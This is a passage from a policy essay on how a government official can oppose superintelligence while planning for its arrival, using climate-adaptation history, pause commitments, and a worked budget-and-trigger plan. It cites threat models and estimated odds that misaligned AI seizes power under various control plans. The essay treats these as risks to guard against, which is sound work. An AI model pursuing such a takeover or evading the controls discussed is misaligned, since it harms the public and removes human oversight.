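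This reply is strong against a superpower but weaker against a single company, because a company can't offer anyone a treaty and, in Gan's model, its rivals would only partly follow if it slowed down. The reply also depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim, made in July 2025, that no race to AGI was under way. They cited, among other things, how little governments were then investing in frontier AI. This claim is the part of their case most likely to be out of date. If the race has begun, they need to show that countries can still get out of it, which is harder than showing that countries shouldn't have started it.

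Even if racing were wise, it wouldn't be preparation in the sense that step 3 requires. If every AI company shut down tomorrow, the official's plan for hospitals would waste some money, but a national programme to reach AGI first would be the only remaining source of the danger. Defenders of such a programme need a lesser-evil argument, which raises all of Gardiner's questions about who made the alternatives so bad, and they can't rely on the much easier case for antidotes.

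Some developers say they would gladly stop if their rivals did. Their position is at least coherent, and a company that isn't mainly trying to be first doesn't fit Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of racing. The official can judge how sincere these developers are by whether they support the inspections and binding speed limits that would let everyone stop together, and whether they keep doing so when they are ahead.

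## Preparing for an outcome while still opposing it

The official can oppose superintelligence and prepare for it without contradicting herself, but she has to keep both efforts going for years in a department where one may slowly displace the other. Campaigners against climate change faced the same problem, and for a long time many of them responded by refusing to prepare.

### How climate campaigners came to accept adaptation

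In the 1980s, most people in climate policy saw adaptation to a changed climate as one sensible option among several. Then campaigners for emission cuts began to treat it as surrender. Al Gore, then an American senator, wrote in 1992 that adaptation showed a "kind of laziness, an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time". *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) quotes *The Economist*, which later wrote that the campaigners saw adaptation much as they might have seen putting out a fire on the Titanic. Somebody should do it, but the main thing was to change course.

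In *Climate change 2007: Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, published in *Nature*, Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) argued that this taboo was hurting people. Emission cuts take decades to affect the climate, so some warming would come whatever governments did. People were also becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions. In the Philippines, officials had begun to plan for the sea to rise by 1 to 3 millimetres a year but ignored groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. The developing countries that would suffer most were asking for help to adapt, as they did in the Delhi Declaration of 2002.

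By 2008 Gore had changed his mind about adaptation. He told *The Economist* that he used to think it took effort away from prevention, but that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. The aims of the 2015 Paris Agreement include limiting warming and improving countries' ability to adapt, and the agreement recognises that larger emission cuts reduce the need for adaptation.

Gore kept campaigning for emission cuts after he accepted adaptation, which shows that a campaigner can accept preparation without giving up on prevention. It doesn't show that adaptation did the campaign no harm. Global emissions are higher now than in 2007, and we can't know whether they would have fallen without adaptation. Even Pielke accepts a version of Gore's old worry. In a comment under his 2008 post, he wrote that there was good reason not to make New Orleans's flood defences as strong as possible, because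 stronger defences would encourage more building in a dangerous place.

The best argument for adaptation, that some of the harm had become unavoidable, applies to the AI that already exists but not yet to superintelligence. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo says that if AI stopped improving today, it would still change society about as much as the internet did, over some twenty years. So the official can defend wage insurance as adaptation to something already happening, but she needs a different defence for a superintelligence plan. Climate damage also comes in degrees, so a country can adapt to part of it. If MIRI is right that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, the Titanic comparison fits superintelligence better than it fitted climate change.

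An argument from *Adaptation to Global Warming* (2010) applies more easily to AI. Climate models can't yet predict what each region will have to adapt to, so nobody can say whether adapting will be cheaper than cutting emissions. The paper treats this as a strong reason to do both. The official knows even less about what living with superintelligence would require, so she should be suspicious of any colleague who is sure that living with it would cost less than stopping it.

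The precedent also has a lesson about funding. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could volunteer money to deal with the extra harm that climate change caused, but not with the floods and storms that poor countries would have suffered anyway. As Pielke and colleagues explain, this made adaptation a cost of failing to cut emissions, so successful climate policy meant not investing in adaptation. A government would repeat the mistake if it paid for disease surveillance out of a superintelligence fund. Surveillance belongs in the health budget, where a successful ban on superintelligence wouldn't cancel it.

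### Plans for different amounts of political will

People who plan for advanced AI often rank their plans by how much effort they expect from governments and companies. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of effort to address the risk that misaligned AI seizes power. Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control.

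| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, under a strong agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, using its lead over rivals | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company with little interest | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | None to speak of |

He puts the risk of a takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The forum essay *The current bottleneck is political will not research* cites his tentative estimate of about 45% for Plan D, which it describes as roughly today's world.

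The essay concludes from these figures that political will matters most, because moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove 84% of the risk. Greenblatt concludes from the same figures that people should concentrate on improving Plans C and D, which makes staff and leaders at AI companies especially important.

Either could be right, depending on how much a year of work can change. Suppose the world has a 60% chance of ending up with Plan D. A campaign that moves one percentage point of that chance to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points. Safety work that cuts the risk under Plan D from 45% to 44% is better, because it lowers the overall risk by 0.6 points. If the campaign could move two percentage points, it would be the better choice, lowering the risk by 0.76 points. A civil servant can do more for a treaty than for a company's safety team, so the official should probably work on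 the treaty even if Greenblatt is right about most people.

However, the figures cover only takeovers. Greenblatt's Plan A is a slow and careful route to very powerful AI, so someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence would regard it as a fallback.

### The odds of a plan, and what to do if it fails

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the US and China slow AI development, ends with superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls this "the least bad plan we currently know of".

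*AI 2040 Plan A* gives a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt its plan or something like it. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if they do, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. These figures imply a chance of about 4% to 17% that governments adopt the plan and it avoids catastrophe. The estimates are also unstable. By early August, a month after publishing the plan, Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of the chance that governments would adopt it, according to Lawfare's *Scaling Laws Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*.

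Semafor said the scenario read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo accepts that the people he addresses will probably not listen, but he told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good". He is right, since an adviser who proposed only what was likely to pass could never ask for anything difficult. But anyone who gives his first choice a 5% to 20% chance also needs to think about what happens if it fails.

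The scenario does describe other plans, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Under Plan B the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time, under Plan C the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety, and Plan D is an open race. Plan S is to shut everything down. Moving to Plan B when Plan A fails would often be a mistake, despite the order the labels imply, because a country that has sabotaged China's data centres will find it harder to reopen talks with China.

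The scenario doesn't recommend Plan S. Its authors sympathise with the plan but think such an agreement would be unstable and hard to get support for. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing, notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, then lapsed. He adds that China might hide about 1.5% of its AI chips from inspectors and use them to build dangerous AI, which the AI Futures Project thinks would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let small laboratories do what now takes a data centre the size of a city. He concludes that countries should use the time a deal gives them to make AI safe within a decade or two.

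Someone who wants a halt can accept most of this and still prefer Plan S, because she would count decades without superintelligence as a great success even if the treaty then lapsed. A critic in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* calls handing over to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and wants campaigners to use the present political momentum to get a shutdown. Nate Soares of MIRI wouldn't choose Plan A either, but he sees some value in it. He doubts it would work as written, because researchers working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, but he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

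One part of the scenario is useful to anyone negotiating a slowdown. If countries keep making chips during a deal that then collapses, they restart the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and it goes faster than if they had never stopped. Kokotajlo therefore wants governments to agree in advance to destroy the data centres built since the deal began. The official should include a similar commitment in her own treaty proposals, or limit chip production, so that a failed halt leaves the world no worse off than before.

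### Whether to ask for what one wants

MIRI openly calls for a halt. It has drafted an international agreement to forestall superintelligence, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. MIRI concedes that governments don't yet have the political will for this. In the meantime, it wants them to build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, which it calls an Off Switch. Governments could then use the Off Switch to impose the halt.

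Some people who want a halt ask in public only for what seems feasible, such as better testing or more transparency. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who campaign against the race to AGI, object that these people are hiding their view. This is a practical problem as well as a moral one. If fifty experts privately want a halt, but each asks for better testing because nobody else is asking for a halt, a minister will reasonably conclude that experts want better testing.

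The usual defence of hiding one's opposition is that people who make radical demands lose influence, which may be true, particularly inside a company or a government. But a person who hides her opposition until the decisive moment has to know roughly when that moment will come, and she can't work that out from forecasts as broad as Ord's. She might have to conceal her view for an entire career, and after ten years of arguing only for better testing she may no longer hold it.

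The official can ask for a smaller measure without concealing anything if she says it is smaller. In a memo to her minister, she could write that she recommends a ban, expects it to fail this year, and thinks the government should fund inspection tools in the meantime. Some civil servants can't campaign in public, but they can usually tell their minister what they think.

Being open about one's view includes being open about its costs. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for trying hard to become able to restrain AI when safety requires it, and holds that even limited or temporary success could matter a great deal. But it also asks advocates of restraint to admit the trade-offs and stay alert to possible new evidence against the restraints actually available.

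### Promises to act later

An if-then commitment is attractive because people who can't agree on whether to slow AI down now may still agree on the conditions under which they would. Someone who thinks a dangerous system is decades away expects the commitment to restrict nothing until then, while someone who expects one next year gets a commitment to slow down when it arrives.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposed an early scheme under which developers would stop when tests revealed dangerous capabilities. It reports that 93% of 51 surveyed experts agreed that AGI labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". But the experts didn't have to agree on what counts as sufficient, and a company and its critics are most likely to disagree about that when a real system fails a test.

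An if-then commitment is also weak if the party that made it can rewrite it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it replaced its safety policy in February 2026. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exempts Anthropic from pausing in a close race, when every company has the strongest reason to neglect safety.

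An invented example shows why voluntary promises to pause tend to fail. Suppose a pause costs a company 10 if its rivals pause too and 50 if they don't, and breaking its promise costs 20 in lost trust. The company will keep the promise if its rivals pause and break it if they don't. Its rivals can work this out, so the promise gives them little reason to pause. If a law added a fine of 40, breaking the promise would cost 60, and the company would pause either way.

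Anthropic can partly defend removing its pledge to pause, since a lone pause may achieve much less than its supporters hope, as Gan's earlier model of the race suggested. But that is a reason to make the pledge jointly or put it into law. Outsiders who had relied on the original pledge also had no say when the company removed it.

IFP proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* prefers a direct cap on risk, for example less than 1% existential risk per company per month, with independent assessors judging the risk. It says this would take more preparation than simpler rules and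 might be difficult to do well.

### When a promise can't be kept

A government might also make promises that turn out to be impossible to keep. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who makes two promises. One is that the combined risk of three companies losing control of AI will never exceed about 5% a month. The other is that no advance will come more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so that a foreign rival can't overtake. The regulator has to commit before anybody knows how productive safety research is.

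The conflict between the two promises follows from a short calculation:

1. Without any safety research, the most capable system in the model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows.
2. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger about 5.8 times, since 2 multiplied by itself 5.8 times is roughly 57.
3. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, so the whole job takes at least 17 months.
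4. Development at full speed takes 18 months, and the second promise allows 12 more, which makes 30.

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the job can be done in 17 months, within the 30 allowed. If it is only half as productive, the job takes at least 34 months, and the regulator has to break one of the promises. This happens whenever productivity is below 57% of the assumed level, no matter how the regulator writes the rule.

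A company needs somewhat more than that minimum because it also has to develop the system. Gan proposes that it spend the first year entirely on safety, then follow its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. This keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in Gan's full-speed scenario. But customers get no service until development finishes after 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

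These figures, like those in Gan's earlier model, are illustrative, and Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule. The calculation is still a good reason to decide in advance which promise to drop if the two conflict. A government that puts the deadline first will accept more danger if safety research makes less progress than hoped. The official would put the ceiling first, because she wants a delay anyway, but she would need an answer for ministers who fear that China will use the delay to catch up.

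### Building the brakes first

Slowing AI development would probably require an agreement that China can verify, and somebody has to build the means of verification before anyone signs. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, asked the US government for groundwork of this kind. A person can support that groundwork without having decided whether to slow down. The signatories were asking for the government to be able to restrain their own employers, which is some evidence that they were sincere.

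The case for starting early depends on how long preparation takes. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. If a president decided in January 2029 to seek a deal with China, and engineers started only then, inspectors might have nothing to install until 2031, which would be too late on Kokotajlo's median forecast.

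The tools also look cheap for what they offer. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other. He estimates that the monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars initially, plus 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. He is promoting the plan, but even if the true cost were several times his estimate, it would be small compared with what companies spend on the data centres.

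Tools for slowing AI development can become a substitute for slowing it. A minister might let the race continue because he believes he could stop it at any time, even though nobody has tried. An official can guard against this by insisting on a rehearsal. For example, two governments could each pause one data centre for a day and check whether the other's inspectors noticed it restart.

### A worked plan

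Suppose the official works for a hypothetical medium-sized country whose parliament votes to seek an international halt to superintelligence. She now runs an office that must pursue the halt and also plan for its failure. The office opens in January 2027 with a budget of 20 million a year.

The first page of her plan reads: "The government seeks a halt. This plan is for use if the halt fails, and is no reason to delay it." She includes that page when she sends the plan to foreign governments, so that none of them takes it to mean that her country has given up on a halt. The page also lists the evidence that would change the government's mind. Members of parliament who fear only a catastrophe might drop their opposition if independent researchers showed that people could control such a system. The page also notes that members who think nobody should build one, even safely, would remain opposed.

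She divides the money into 12 million for the halt, 6 million for coping without it, and 2 million for outside reviewers. The first two budgets have separate teams so that the backup doesn't take up everyone's attention. One minister oversees both budgets, to avoid the mistake of Ihori and McGuire's uncoordinated island. He can move money between them only if he publishes a signed decision with his reasons.

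Next come the triggers. She gives each one an action for both teams.

| If this happens | To pursue the halt | To prepare for its failure |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China open formal talks on limiting AI | Offer inspectors and a data centre for a trial | Carry on as planned |
| Independent assessors find that AI does more than half of the research at a leading company | Call publicly for an emergency halt | Staff the crisis centre and rehearse shutting down a data centre |
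| Governments reject a treaty, or one lapses | Publish a new strategy within 90 days | Get the wage-insurance payment system ready |
| Assessors confirm that an AI system outperforms experts at nearly every intellectual task | Seek a joint freeze on anything more capable | Bring emergency powers into force |

Without an action in the middle column, people would shift from opposing superintelligence to coping with it after each piece of bad news, and after three or four pieces nobody would be left working on the halt.

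Under the plan, the government's chief scientist decides whether a trigger's condition has been met. She has 14 days after the assessors report, and if she hasn't decided by then, both actions start automatically. Only parliament can change the triggers, and changes take effect after six months, so ministers can't remove a promise when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did. A badly written trigger could force the government to do something foolish, so a two-thirds vote can suspend a trigger for 30 days.

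Under the plan, emergency powers end after 90 days unless parliament renews them. Each measure for coping, and any contract with an AI developer, lapses after two years unless the reviewers find that it would still work and that the country still needs it. The aim of a halt has no expiry date, and parliament can abandon it only by a vote.

Suppose the assessors report in March 2028 that AI does 55% of the research at one American company. The chief scientist hesitates, the 14 days pass, and both actions begin. The foreign minister calls for an emergency halt, but no large country responds. The crisis team's rehearsal goes badly because the cloud company takes nine hours to find someone with the authority to switch off a machine. The minister moves 2 million from the halt budget to fix this and publishes his reasons. The halt team spends its remaining 10 million on persuading other middle-sized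 countries to make the same call together.

By 2029 the fallback may have started to become the aim, and the reviewers look for signs of it:

- The halt team gets less than half of the money, and nobody has signed a decision to reduce it.
- Vacancies in the halt team stay open for months while the crisis team fills its own within weeks.
- A minister mentions the plan when explaining why the country won't sign a treaty.
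- New measures depend on buying more from the companies that are trying to build superintelligence.
- Drafts begin to say "when superintelligence arrives" where they used to say "if the halt fails".

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. If every large country has firmly rejected a halt, moving money to preparation may be the right decision, for the same reason that an expensive form of prevention stopped being worth buying in the job-loss example. So the reviewers first ask the minister for his reasons. If he has none, they can freeze new spending on coping, except for measures with everyday uses, until he restores the halt team's budget or asks parliament to drop the aim. If parliament drops it, the official must remove the plan's first page and tell the governments that received the plan.
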